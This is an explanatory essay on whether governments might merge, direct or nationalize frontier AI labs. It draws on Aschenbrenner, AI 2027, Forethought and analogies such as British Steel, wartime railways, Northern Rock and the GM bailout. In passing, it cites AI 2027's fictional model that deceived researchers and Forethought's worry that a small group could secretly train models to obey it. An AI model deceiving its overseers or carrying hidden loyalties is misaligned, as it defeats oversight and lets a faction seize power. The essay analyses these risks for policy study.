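Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known prediction of a merger between AI labs. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he expects the US government to be running a project to build superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans, by 2027 or 2028. The leading labs merge into it "voluntarily", a word that he puts in quotation marks. His argument has five main premises:

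1. Superintelligence will be a decisive military technology, and a lead of a few months could settle a conflict.
2. No private company can stop China from stealing its model weights without help from intelligence agencies, strict vetting and guarded data centres.
3. No chief executive should command something this powerful, and only the government has a tested chain of command.
4. Competing labs will neglect safety, so they need to coordinate if they are to slow down at a dangerous moment.
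5. Staying ahead of China requires the best scientists and every available chip to work on one effort.

Only the last two give much support to a merger. The others support a large role for the state, which it could also have if the labs stayed separate. Aschenbrenner suggests the government's relationship with the labs might resemble the Pentagon's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, but those companies compete with each other. He also thinks a joint venture between the labs, cloud providers and the government could be enough, without literal nationalization.

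Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, points to a tension between this plan and Aschenbrenner's professed belief in private enterprise, and calls the plan "the largest peacetime industrial nationalisation in American history". That is too strong for a proposal in which the companies might stay private. Aschenbrenner says his main claim is a prediction, though he adds that if the project is inevitable, starting early would be better. As of early December 2026, no such merger appears to have happened. The leading developers signed the September accord as separate companies, and the bills in Congress are written as if they will stay separate. Aschenbrenner's timeline runs to 2028, so the prediction could still come true.

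*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes a merger in more detail. The companies in it are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match humans at all intellectual work. In one of its two endings, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, has shut down its best model because it deceived researchers, and a Chinese rival is catching up. The president uses the Defense Production Act to close the AGI projects of the five American companies closest behind OpenBrain and sell most of their computing power to it. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20 to 50 per cent, against about 10 per cent for its Chinese rival. A committee of five to ten executives and five to ten officials, including the president, oversees the merged project.

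In the scenario, the other companies' leaders get places in the merged project in return for accepting token payments and not suing. According to the scenario, this cooperation makes the plan legally and politically possible. The real Act no longer lets the government requisition property, so an unwilling owner would have a strong case in court.

### Would one project be safer?

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, examines these arguments most fully. Forethought is a research organization that studies how societies might handle very advanced AI.

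The argument for pooling computing power depends on a merged lab using the extra chips well and on China not catching up by doing the same. Suppose an American lab is ten months from a breakthrough and its Chinese rival is twelve months away. Half of the American lab's remaining work depends on computing power, and a merger gives it 2.5 times as much, as in *AI 2027*. That half takes two months instead of five, so the American lead grows from two months to five. If the labs lose three months to reorganization, the gain disappears. Forethought expects a merged project to be more bureaucratic and possibly less inventive, and thinks China might well merge its own labs in response.

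A merged lab would have no American competitor to lose customers to if it delayed a risky training run. A longer lead over China would also give it more time to pause. But its leaders would have to choose to use the lead that way, and a government that had justified the merger as a way to beat China might find a pause politically difficult. Rivalry also has benefits, since it gives labs a reason to examine each other's models and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. Forethought thinks that regulation could prevent much of the harmful racing while keeping these benefits.

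Security is the strongest argument for a merger. If each of five labs had a 10 per cent chance of losing its weights to spies in a year, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one theft would be

$$1 - 0.9^5 \approx 41\%.$$

Even if a merged lab were four times as likely to suffer a theft as any one of the five, the country would be slightly safer by this measure. But spies would try harder to get into the merged lab, and a theft would give them the country's best model. The government could also help guard separate labs. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which draws on interviews with over 100 specialists, warns that even a single national project would be hard to secure.

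A merged lab is also a single point of failure. If its safety methods have a flaw, no American rival will be trying a different approach. An attack that stops its data centres could stop the whole American effort. *AI 2027* makes the same point about China's centralized project, which becomes more secure but has to add internal checks because so much depends on it.

Forethought worries most about concentrated power. A single lab would have no competitors with the expertise to expose wrongdoing, and less reason to sell its best models to the public. It would be closer to the government, because a president can pay much more attention to one lab than to five. A small group might secretly train the lab's models to obey the group, and few outsiders could detect this. The government could impose checks, such as requiring the lab to sell access, but it could later remove them, whereas a company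 with rivals has to sell good products to survive.

Aschenbrenner replies that the US government already has the power to kill or subdue its own population, and that its laws, courts and traditions have held for centuries. One safeguard he cites is that generals can refuse illegal orders. A superintelligence project could weaken that safeguard, because AI systems might do the work of the people who would have refused.

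Forethought's best guess is that a merger would do more harm than good, though it is very unsure. It puts the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 per cent. A reader who puts that risk at 50 per cent could accept the rest of its analysis and still favour a merger, if the merger would slow the race. Forethought also suggests a compromise in which a central project only trains models and tests their safety, then gives private companies access to models nearly as good as its best. The companies would adapt these models and compete to sell them.

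More recent work has focused more on how to design AGI projects. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) analyses a project under direct US government control and identifies seven features to reduce its risks. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (January 2026) considers a joint project between governments, but Forethought said it did not currently plan to continue most of that work.

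### Fewer companies that can refuse

A merger can increase the state's power over AI even if the state gets no shares and no seat on the board. Suppose there are five labs, each with an independent 30 per cent chance of refusing a government request. Some requests work only if every lab agrees, such as keeping a certain capability from the public. The chance that at least one lab refuses is

$$1 - 0.7^5 \approx 83\%.$$

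After a merger it is 30 per cent, and probably lower, because the merged lab would depend on the state for permission to exist as a monopoly and perhaps for security and money. Researchers who objected could not move to an American competitor, and customers who disliked the result would have no comparable alternative.

A merger instead weakens the state's position when it needs only one willing supplier. If each of the five labs independently has a 30 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that all five refuse is $0.3^5$, or about 0.2 per cent. The Pentagon could turn to OpenAI when Anthropic rejected its terms, but a single company combining the two labs would have had much more bargaining power. The Navy faced the same problem with RCA. A government that merges the labs therefore has good reason to take other powers over the new company at the same time, such as a golden share or a say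 in choosing its leaders.

### Taking a merged lab apart

A government that wanted to reverse a merger would find AI labs harder to separate than railways. Tracks and stations stay where they are, but researchers from merged labs would soon learn each other's methods and write code that depended on both labs' earlier work. They would keep that knowledge even if a court divided the legal rights to it. California, where several leading labs are based, also refuses to enforce most contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor, so a separation plan could not reliably keep researchers at the company it assigned them to.

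The model weights can't be divided, because no part of a jointly trained model came from just one lab. Each successor could take a complete copy at almost no cost, but both would then start with the same hidden flaws, and there would be two sets of weights to guard. Alternatively, each could go back to the last model it trained before the merger. After two years that model would probably be too far behind to sell, and training a replacement would take money, time and chips. If the smaller labs had sold their chips, as in *AI 2027*, they would first have to buy or rent new ones.

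Earlier mergers were slow or impossible to reverse even without these problems. It took the US government until 1932, 13 years after RCA was created, to get two of its large shareholders, General Electric and Westinghouse, to agree to give up their stakes. UBS absorbed Credit Suisse's main company in May 2024, so by the time the court ruled on the bonds there was no separate bank to restore. In 1998 Pentagon officials told the Air & Space Forces Association how they could preserve competition among the merged contractors, such as by inviting foreign bidders or putting firewalls inside companies, but none of their methods involved breaking up a contractor.

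A state that wanted to be able to separate the labs again would have to prepare before the merger. It could keep each lab as a separate legal company, have the labs lend staff and chips to the joint project instead of transferring them, and store copies of each lab's weights and code from the day before the merger. These copies would become less useful with every new generation of models, so separation would be most practical in the first few months, when it would be too early to tell whether the merger had worked.

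## Taking over the company

People use "seizure" to mean three different things. A state can direct a company without changing who owns it, run it temporarily, or take ownership of it.

| | Directing | Operating | Taking title |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | British Steel, April 2025 to July 2026 | US railways, 1917 to 1920 | Northern Rock, 2008 |
| Who owns the company? | Its existing owner | Its existing shareholders | The state |
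| Who appoints the managers? | The company, unless a minister orders otherwise | The state | The state |
| Who bears the losses? | The owner on paper, but the state if its loans go unpaid | The state | The state, once it takes over |
| Who receives compensation? | Nobody, unless ministers choose to pay | The owners, as a fixed sum every year | The former owners, once, if a valuer finds that the company was worth anything |

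### Directing British Steel

British Steel's plant at Scunthorpe has the last two working blast furnaces in the UK. Its Chinese owner, Jingye, said it was losing £700,000 a day. In March 2025 it turned down £500 million of state aid and began a consultation on closing the furnaces, which are costly and hard to restart once they cool. Officials had no legal power to stop this, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the government's intervention in British Steel's Scunthorpe site* (2026). On 28 March they advised ministers that there was no affordable way to keep making steel there. Three days later they learned that orders for raw materials were falling through.

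The UK Parliament passed the *Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025* as an emergency law in one day, Saturday 12 April. The Act, which has no end date, lets a minister give directions to a steel company if its equipment might fall out of use and the minister considers keeping it running to be in the public interest. The directions can require the company to sign contracts, appoint officers, make payments or stay out of insolvency proceedings. If the company disobeys, or seems likely to, the minister can do anything the company could do to keep the equipment running, enter the site by force, and charge the cost to the company or its parent group. Disobeying a direction can lead to up to two years in prison.

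Jingye still owned all the shares, but officials barred its representatives from the site and from the company's accounts. British Steel had an interim chief executive two days later. By the end of January 2026 the government had issued 17 instructions and spent £377 million, mostly on raw materials, wages and energy. By law, this support is a debt that British Steel owes the state. But the National Audit Office saw no clear sign that the company could repay it, so taxpayers were probably bearing losses that legally belonged to Jingye.

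The government took ownership 15 months after it took control. Talks about buying the company had failed, and the UK's *Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Act 2026* became law on 15 July 2026. It lets ministers take either a steel company's shares or its property, rights and liabilities. The title of the *British Steel Limited Property Transfer Regulations 2026* suggests that ministers chose the property. The transfer took effect on 16 July.

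A minister told MPs that day that an independent valuer would decide on compensation, which "could be nil" (Hansard's *British Steel*, 2026). Amendments to the bill ensured the valuer would consider environmental and safety liabilities (Westminster Brief's *Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Bill*), which could be large on a site where people have made steel for more than 130 years. Jingye says it invested over £1.2 billion. Global Times' *China's Jingye Group demands full compensation from UK over British Steel nationalization* (2026) reports that the company has begun consultations under an investment treaty. It was still demanding payment in late August (Arnoldi's *Chinese steelmaker Jingye warns UK government may deter more international investment*, 2026). No valuation appears to have come out by early December.

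### Operating the American railways

In late 1917 American railways could not handle the traffic of the First World War. Loaded freight cars queued outside the eastern ports while other regions ran short of them, and the companies were slow to share equipment with their competitors. President Woodrow Wilson took over the railways on 28 December, under a 1916 law that allowed this in wartime. In 1952, by contrast, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress.

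Shareholders kept their railways and received a kind of rent. The Federal Control Act of March 1918 guaranteed each company a yearly payment equal to its average operating income over the three years to June 1917. A railway that had averaged $10 million would get $10 million, however much the government earned or lost by running it. The guarantees totalled roughly $900 million a year across the industry.

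William McAdoo, the Treasury secretary, ran the railways as a single system. His staff sent freight by the most direct route regardless of who owned the track, pooled freight cars and terminals, cut competing passenger trains and ordered locomotives to standard designs. In May 1918 he removed the companies' presidents from day-to-day control and appointed federal managers who answered to him, though many came from the same companies.

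Federal control of the railroads lasted 26 months and cost the Treasury about $1.1 billion. Part of this loss came from political decisions to raise wages and then hold freight rates down in 1919 while costs kept rising. The loss is therefore a poor measure of how efficiently the government ran the trains.

The 1918 law required the government to return the railways within 21 months of a peace treaty. McAdoo wanted a five-year extension, and the railway unions campaigned for permanent public ownership. Congress rejected both ideas. Under the Transportation Act of 1920, the owners got their railways back on 1 March, with guaranteed income for another six months, but they had less control than before the takeover. The Act gave the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railway regulator, new powers over minimum rates, mergers, the closing of lines and the issue of shares and bonds. The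 companies and the government then spent years settling claims over how well the government had maintained the track and equipment.

### Taking title to Northern Rock

The 2025 steel law was the first since 2008 to give ministers such powers in response to a crisis in one industry, according to American Legal Blogger's *UK passes emergency legislation to authorize public interest directions* (2025). The 2008 law concerned banks, and the government first used it on Northern Rock, a mortgage lender that relied heavily on short-term borrowing. That borrowing dried up in the summer of 2007. When news broke in September that the Bank of England was lending to Northern Rock, customers queued to withdraw their savings. The government looked for a private buyer, rejected the offers, and took all the shares on 22 February 2008.

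The shareholders were entitled to what an independent valuer judged their shares had been worth. But the law required the valuer to assume that the state had withdrawn its loans and would provide no more, and the compensation order added the assumption that the bank was in administration, a form of insolvency. Suppose a bank has assets of £100 billion and debts of £97 billion, including £25 billion owed to the central bank. Its shareholders' stake seems to be worth £3 billion. But if the central bank demands its money and the bank has to sell everything quickly at a 5 per cent discount, it raises £95 billion, less than it owes, and the shares are worthless.

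The valuer, Andrew Caldwell, reached that conclusion about Northern Rock in December 2009. The shares had last traded at about 90 pence. Shareholders argued that the bank had been solvent and merely short of cash, and that it was unfair to value it as if the state had not lent it money. British judges and later the European Court of Human Rights rejected their case, because the state did not have to pay shareholders for value that depended on its own support.

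The owners of an American AI developer would have more protection. The US Constitution requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property, which normally means its market value. Buying a developer worth $1 trillion would cost about as much as the US spends on its armed forces in a year. An administration could try to lower the price by first ordering the developer's best models off the market. When courts set compensation, they usually ignore a fall in value that the planned taking caused, but owners might find it hard to prove that an export-control order was part of such a plan.

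### What the state would have to capture

The Scunthorpe furnaces and the railway tracks stayed where they were when their owners changed, but much of what makes an AI developer valuable could leave or belongs to somebody else.

The model weights are the easiest part to take. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Over a connection of ten gigabits per second, copying it takes

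$$\frac{2 \times 10^{12} \times 8}{10^{10}} = 1{,}600 \text{ seconds},$$

or about 27 minutes. The company would still have its own copy, so a government that wanted to be the only holder would also have to find and remove every other copy, including those on cloud companies' servers. If it only wanted to use the model, it could order the company to hand over a copy and leave the ownership alone.

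Computing power is harder to take. A state that bought all of Anthropic's shares would not own the Amazon and Google data centres that Anthropic uses. It would take over Anthropic's contracts with Amazon and Google, but commercial contracts often let the other side renegotiate or leave when a company changes hands. Congress could override such clauses, or the government could use priority orders to reserve the chips. Foreign customers and suppliers would be harder to bind. According to the Cairo Review, a direct takeover would also raise questions of liability, intellectual property, antitrust and constitutional law that nobody could settle quickly. A transfer of property like the one at British Steel might avoid some of these questions, because the state could try to take the weights and leave the old company with its lawsuits.

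Staff are the hardest part of a company to take over, because no American government can make researchers stay. When OpenAI's board used its legal power to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. The board could not run the company without them, and a government that owned OpenAI would have the same problem.

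Compensation could make this worse. Suppose a researcher is due to receive $10 million in shares over four years. If the state takes the company and pays her nothing, she loses her main financial reason to stay. If it pays her in full on the first day, she can afford to leave. The state could instead pay her in instalments for as long as she stays, which need not be expensive by industry standards. Paying 500 key researchers $10 million a year each would cost $5 billion a year, or half a per cent of the price of a $1 trillion company.

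Money wouldn't keep people who object to military work or who no longer trust the management. It also can't make the people who stay keep working well together. Much of what researchers know is informal, such as which experiments failed, which colleague can fix a failing training run and whose hunches are usually right. But staff don't always resent a takeover. Railway workers got higher wages under federal control and wanted it to continue, and the steel unions welcomed the nationalization of British Steel. Some AI researchers might prefer public ownership too, especially in a war.

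If half the researchers left a nationalized lab, the weights of its existing models would still work as well as on the day of the takeover. The state could use them for cyber operations or intelligence analysis for as long as they remained good enough. The departures would mainly make it harder to train the next model.

### "Potential nationalization" in the Senate

The Cairo Review found the phrase "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" in a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican. The phrase had appeared earlier in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced in September 2025. Their bill would set up a Department of Energy programme to test advanced AI systems. The programme would also develop options for government oversight, including nationalization, if artificial superintelligence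 seemed likely to arise.

The passage therefore calls for officials to consider nationalization, but an administration would need another law to take over a lab. Still, senators from both parties were willing to put the idea in a bill, and an essay in The Cairo Review describes the wording as an early sign of contingency planning. The essay suggests that a takeover would become more likely if a model reached a dangerous level of ability, officials learned of a major training run too late, the military came to depend on a lab, or China made a breakthrough.

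### Why take title if the state can already command?

A state that can already give a company orders may gain little by owning it. The Commerce Department took two Anthropic models off the market without buying a share. A state that takes over a company also has to pay compensation, cover the company's losses and answer for its actions. The Cairo Review concludes that China has less need to seize its AI companies because it can already steer them through reviews, registration rules and control over computing power.

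British Steel is good evidence for the opposite view, because ministers decided that they needed to own the company even though they could already give its managers orders and keep its owner, Jingye, off the site. The 2025 Act allowed directions only to keep existing equipment in safe use, so ministers could not use it to replace the furnaces with cleaner ones. Only about £1 million of the government's spending up to January 2026 went into investment, and production missed its targets almost every week, partly because the equipment was old. In May 2026 the minister Chris McDonald (2026) told Parliament that the government had been unable to agree on a future for the company under its existing owner. In Grossman and Hart's terms, Jingye still held the residual rights of control despite the state's long list of specific rights.

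A power to order a company to keep operating would be even less useful at an AI developer. A steelworks that makes the same rails for ten years is still useful, but a lab that only keeps its current model running soon has nothing anyone wants to buy. Most of its value depends on what it builds next, and officials would struggle to write an order for research nobody has done yet. So the case for ownership is strongest if the state wants to choose the lab's research for years. The state can stop a release or use an existing model more cheaply by issuing orders.

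But ownership lets the state direct a company only for as long as governments want to keep it. The state created British Steel in 1967 by nationalizing the industry, sold it in 1988, and briefly regained it in 2019 after a private owner failed. The company was sold to Jingye in 2020. The present government already says the company will need private investment.

A state could own the assets without employing the researchers. The US government owns the laboratories that design its nuclear weapons, but it pays contractors to run them, and most of the scientists work for the contractors. A government might similarly take ownership of an AI company's model weights and data centres and pay the company to continue the research. The government would then decide what to build and who could use it, but it would still have to offer terms that the company and its staff would accept.

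## Where soft nationalization begins

Ordinary nationalization happens on a specific date. British Steel's property, for example, passed from a company owned by Jingye to the state on 16 July 2026. Soft nationalization is much harder to date because writers use the term for different things.

### What writers mean by the term

Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke, who research AI governance, adopted the term "soft nationalization" in August 2024 while arguing against predictions, such as Aschenbrenner's, of a single government project. They define total nationalization as a government taking full ownership and control of private companies. Soft nationalization is a wide range of policies that increase a government's control over an industry and may let it reach its main goals without full ownership. They expected the US government to use more of these policies as its security worries grew, and to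 take over the labs outright only as a last resort. One reason was the cost, since Nvidia alone was then worth about $3 trillion.

Their list has 13 groups of levers. The mildest include government contracts and reports on large training runs. The strongest include making the state the only distributor of advanced AI, putting key researchers on the government payroll, and buying all of a lab's shares. Buying all the shares is total nationalization by their own definition, so it doesn't belong on a list of soft nationalization levers. The list also includes levers too mild to count. One reader objected that most American industries are heavily regulated without being soft-nationalized, and they conceded that the term did not suit many of the individual levers, especially monitoring and oversight.

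The essay in The Cairo Review arranges similar measures in stages. The state first gains visibility through reports, model evaluations and security requirements. It then moves to conditional permission, where officials hold back certain releases, restrict the weights and influence who may use the riskiest abilities. In the operational integration stage, labs do classified development, depend on military and intelligence customers, and let the government direct some of their capacity. Hard nationalization becomes a serious option only if all this fails or a crisis occurs.

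The essay concluded in June 2026 that soft nationalization was "already underway" in the United States. It predicts that the labs will end up much like defence contractors, possibly less through legislation than through improvised responses to crises. The Atlantic had used the term similarly that April. According to a summary of Wong and Shroff's *What Happens If America Nationalizes AI?*, the government was already pursuing soft nationalization through board appointments, military contracts and officials embedded in the labs.

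Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, uses the term differently. In an article of 8 June 2026, he used "hard" for outright government ownership and "soft" for equity stakes or wealth-sharing partnerships. He rejects both and would prefer broad-based taxes or generally applicable regulations. Some rules in the Cairo Review's first stage could therefore be part of Thierer's alternative to soft nationalization. He would count a 5 per cent stake without votes as soft nationalization, even though it would give officials no say over any model.

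### Four possible thresholds

None of these writers says exactly where ordinary regulation stops. There are at least four places to draw the line:

- Ownership: the state owns a share of the company, however small.
- Veto: the state can stop a core decision, such as releasing a model or closing a plant.
- Direction: the state can make the company do something it would not have chosen.
- No exit: the company can no longer refuse the state's demands or leave the arrangement at a cost it could survive.

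For all four, the state must already have applied the power to the company in question. If holding the power were enough, the Defense Production Act would have soft-nationalized most of American industry in 1950.

Intel, US Steel, the Fable 5 directive and the September accord are useful test cases because the state's powers differ so much between them. Two typical companies are also useful: a defence manufacturer that sells everything it makes to a single ministry and needs permission to export, and a drug company that sells to the public but needs a regulator's approval for each new medicine.

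| Case | Ownership | Veto | Direction | No exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | Yes | No | No | No. The shares give the state no orders for Intel to refuse |
| US Steel | Yes, through one share that earns nothing | Yes | In effect. A veto on closing a plant keeps it running | Yes. The veto is in the company's charter |
| Fable 5 directive | No | Yes | No. It only forbade access | Yes, for 18 days |
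| September accord | No | No | No | No. A company that ignores it faces no penalty |
| Defence manufacturer | No | Yes, over exports | Yes, because the ministry can threaten to stop buying | Yes. It may refuse in law but would go bankrupt |
| Drug company | No | Yes, over each new medicine | Only in small matters, such as changing a label | Yes, unless it gives up the market |

The accord is the easiest case. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) gives its formal name as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" and describes the result as self-regulation. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) adds that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had previously promised to. But Trump spoke of a committee of about ten people to "watch over the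 whole enterprise". If that committee gained real powers, or Congress wrote the steps into law, the answers could change.

### Results that supporters would reject

Ownership is the simplest test to apply because shareholdings are recorded. *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State* (Klaassen, 2026) reports that the US government had stakes in 40 companies by November. If any stake counted as soft nationalization, all 40 would qualify, but so would the thousands of companies in which Norway's oil fund holds a little stock, and nobody thinks Norway has nationalized them. A minimum stake of 10 per cent would exclude those companies, but it would also exclude Intel, in which the US government holds 9.9 per cent, and US Steel, in which it holds a single share.

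Thierer's own evidence suggests that government control doesn't depend on ownership. He fears that a government with stakes in AI companies would pressure them over their models' output, and he cites how the administration stopped US Steel from closing an Illinois plant. The administration could do that because it had a veto, which its Intel shares don't provide. His definition also leaves out the Fable 5 directive, which came four days after his article, though a defender of free markets would presumably dislike that order at least as much as a passive stake.

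Supporters of the ownership test could answer that passive shares are more political than they look. The LPE Project sees the structure of the Intel deal, "capital without control, ownership without governance", as a way of making a huge public investment appear non-political. That may be a good criticism of the deal, but the complaint is that the state avoids responsibility for what it owns, which is nearly the opposite of complaining that it runs Intel.

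The veto test gives plausible results for Intel, US Steel and Fable 5, but not for the drug company. A regulator can keep any new medicine off the market, and that decision matters as much to a drug company as a release decision does to an AI lab. Yet hardly anyone would say that governments have soft-nationalized the drug industry.

Supporters could exclude laws that apply to a whole industry, as the UN's statisticians do. Under that rule, the government's informal request that OpenAI delay GPT-5.6 could count as soft nationalization because it concerned one company, but the MONITOR Act, which would require approval for every frontier model, would not. The problem is that Congress could then end soft nationalization by making the same practice compulsory for every developer.

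The no-exit test has the same problem with the drug company and a worse one with law in general, since no company can refuse to pay its taxes. The test could be limited to open-ended demands, where the company can't predict what the state will require next. This would exclude the drug company, whose regulator must follow published standards. It would probably also exclude US Steel, because the list of vetoes is fixed, even though most people who use the test would want US Steel to count.

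The veto test and the no-exit test are also awkward to apply to short-lived controls. By either test, the Fable 5 directive soft-nationalized Anthropic, and the state reprivatized it less than three weeks later.

The direction test works best for the drug company. A regulator can reject a medicine or order a new warning label, but it can't tell the company which disease to work on. The test works less well for Fable 5, which it excludes because the state only forbade something. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, stresses that two of the country's most capable models "went dark worldwide" because of the government. Many people who worry about state direction of AI would call that their best example.

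The test is also too broad. If a factory must fill the army's order for boots before a shop's, the army has directed the factory but not nationalized it. The test should therefore require that the state be able to direct a core decision repeatedly. A priority order for boots would not meet this condition, but a standing power to make Anthropic remove safeguards from one model after another would. Hegseth's threat in February 2026 to use the Defense Production Act was a step toward such a power.

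### Many small steps

Words like "core" and "repeatedly" are imprecise, and states often gain power gradually. In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, Kalash (2026) thinks nationalization begins with things like equity stakes, subsidies, dependence on government purchases and export controls, and writes that it "rarely begins with a flag being planted on private property". If so, it may be impossible to say which step began the nationalization.

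Philosophers call this kind of problem the sorites paradox, after the Greek word for a heap. One grain of sand is not a heap, and adding one grain never seems to turn something that isn't a heap into one, which appears to imply that there are no heaps.

Suppose a law makes a lab set aside 1 per cent of its computing power for work that officials choose. Nobody would call this soft nationalization. If the share then rises by one percentage point a year, each increase seems too small to matter, but after 99 of them officials choose everything the lab's computers do, including every training run. The lab is then less independent than it was at the start, so some of the increases must have made a difference.

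The usual reply is that a word can have clear cases without a precise boundary. Nobody can identify the hair whose loss makes a man bald, but many men are clearly bald or clearly not. Similarly, people who disagree about how to classify a lab that gives up 40 per cent of its computing power can still agree about 1 per cent and 90 per cent.

American property law has managed with a similarly vague term for a century. In *Pennsylvania Coal v. Mahon* (1922), the Supreme Court held that a regulation that "goes too far" is a taking of property, for which the state must pay, but it did not define "too far." *Penn Central* (1978) gave judges factors to weigh, including the economic harm to the owner and the owner's reasonable expectations. When certainty matters more than fairness in each case, legislators can set an arbitrary threshold, such as the $10^{26}$ operations in the FRONTIER Act.

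Most of the American AI cases of 2026 are in the middle, where clear cases at the two ends are not much help. But real steps are rarely as even as percentage points. In the terms of the control profile, a state gains a new kind of power, usually on a particular day, when it goes from only knowing about a release to being able to forbid it, or from forbidding to directing.

Combinations like the one that put pressure on the imaginary Birch are harder to notice. Checking only whether each new measure crosses the line would miss them. Whenever the state adds a power over the company, the whole set of powers needs another look.

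### A political word

Another objection is that "soft nationalization" is a political term that adds nothing to a list of the state's powers. The term is useful in political arguments. Thierer groups hard and soft nationalization as "AI socialism". Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) uses the word against Republicans who support government stakes. In June 2026, Palantir CEO Alex Karp warned other executives that "the momentum is on the side of people who want to nationalize" the labs, as Fortune (2026) reported. That same week, Bernie Sanders's plan for the government to own half of the large AI companies was in the news.

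Another comment on Cheng and Katzke's proposal was that people who would be comfortable with monitoring and oversight might become more sceptical if they heard these measures called soft nationalization.

The same American deals have several other names. Eichensehr and Deeks (2026), in *National Security and the New Command Economy*, find "overtones of a command economy" in the Intel and US Steel deals and in the chipmakers' payments for export licences. An article from the Council on Foreign Relations uses the term "American state capitalism", and the Cato Institute writes of "partial nationalization". These writers largely agree about what the government did but compare it to different things.

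The objection is right when the term describes a single company. Once investors and customers have the company's full control profile, the phrase "soft nationalization" adds no information they could use. A judge wouldn't need it either. When a court finds that a regulation went too far, the state owes compensation, but no American statute attaches any consequence to soft nationalization.

A list of powers also has to include their practical effects, because a power's name alone can mislead. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology policy, correctly classifies the Fable 5 directive as an export ban, but that category doesn't show that American customers lost access to the models too.

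The term "soft nationalization" is more useful for making predictions. Cheng and Katzke expect that a government will not buy a company if it can get what it wants by other means. A list of powers does not contain this prediction, which could be wrong. British ministers took ownership of British Steel even though they could already direct its managers. Researchers need some name for the situation between regulation and ownership to study when governments stop there and when they go on to take ownership.

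### The best threshold and its cost

The amended direction test works best, mainly because it fits the word "nationalization". Nationalization puts the state in the place of an owner, who can decide what the company will build next, whereas a government that can only forbid must wait for the company to propose something. The test also clearly covers a real case, British Steel in the months before its nationalization, which the ownership test would miss.

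By this standard, no American AI developer appears to have been soft-nationalized as of early December 2026. The Cairo Review's June verdict that the process was "underway" was therefore premature, unless the word only meant that the government had taken some early steps. Fable 5 is the closest case. The directive was a ban, but to get it lifted Anthropic agreed to devote staff teams and computing power to government priorities, as an owner might ask, though no statute obliges it to continue. Even the ban is somewhat uncertain, because the government had not disclosed the order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* appeared, so outsiders had to rely on Anthropic's description.

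The drawback of the direction test is that it gives a late warning. A state could read every lab's test results, station officials in the labs' offices and block any model it disliked, and none of this would count as soft nationalization. People who consider a release veto dangerous would have to argue against the veto itself rather than call it soft nationalization. They would also have to watch for officials who use the veto as a bargaining tool, since a state can come to direct a company that way without any change in the law.

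## Temporary control and how it ends

Governments that take over a company in a crisis usually promise to give it back. The US government returned the railways to their owners in 1920, after 26 months. But it took control of two mortgage companies, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, in September 2008 and still controlled them in early December 2026.

How much a government can decide during temporary control depends on the legal form of that control. One form is a rescue stake, the shares a state takes in return for saving a failing company. With a majority of the shares, the state can choose the directors, but the managers still run the business.

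In a trusteeship, the owner keeps legal title to the company but loses the right to manage it. A trustee appointed by the government exercises the owner's powers, including choosing the managers.

A conservatorship goes further, because a public body takes over the powers of the shareholders, directors and officers. It is meant to preserve the company and make it sound again, whereas a receivership winds a company up. According to Fannie Mae's *2025 Form 10-K*, an annual report for investors, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), which is both the company's conservator and its regulator, elects the directors. They owe their loyalty to the agency alone, and ordinary shareholders can't vote on anything.

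The table covers six cases, five from the 2008 financial crisis. The last column compares the cash the state put in with the cash it got back. These figures are not adjusted for inflation or the state's borrowing costs, so they make slower exits look better than they were.

| Company | Date taken | Peak state stake | Money put in | Exit | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Motors | July 2009 | 60.8% | $49.5 billion | December 2013 | $10.5 billion loss |
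| AIG | September 2008 | 92% | Up to $182 billion | December 2012 | $22.7 billion gain |
| Lloyds | January 2009 | About 43% | £20.3 billion | May 2017 | £0.9 billion gain |
| Royal Bank of Scotland, now NatWest | Late 2008 | 84.4% | £45.5 billion | May 2025 | £10.5 billion loss |
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | September 2008 | An unused right to buy 79.9% of each | $191 billion | None | About $110 billion ahead so far |
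| Rosneft's German units | September 2022 | None | Nothing for shares | None | None |

### General Motors and AIG

General Motors was running out of cash by the end of 2008 because car sales had collapsed. The Obama administration pushed out its chief executive in March 2009 and took the company through a 40-day bankruptcy that summer. The government put in $49.5 billion and received 912 million shares, or 60.8 per cent of the reorganized company, according to ABF Journal. The government helped choose the new board but promised to stay out of daily management.

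The U.S. Treasury sold 412 million of its GM shares when the company returned to the stock market in November 2010. It reported that by the end of that year it had recovered $23.1 billion and still held 500 million shares. To recover the remaining $26.4 billion, it needed to sell those shares for about $53 each, but investors had paid $33 a share in the November offering.

The Treasury sold no GM shares for two years because every sale meant recording a loss, as *US sells remaining GM stock* (2013) explains. In December 2012 it sold 200 million shares back to GM for $27.50 each and announced that it would sell the rest by March 2014. It sold the last of them on 9 December 2013. In Associated Press' *Government sells remaining stake in GM* (2013), Treasury Secretary Jacob Lew defends the $10.5 billion loss by saying that the country would otherwise have lost more than a million jobs.

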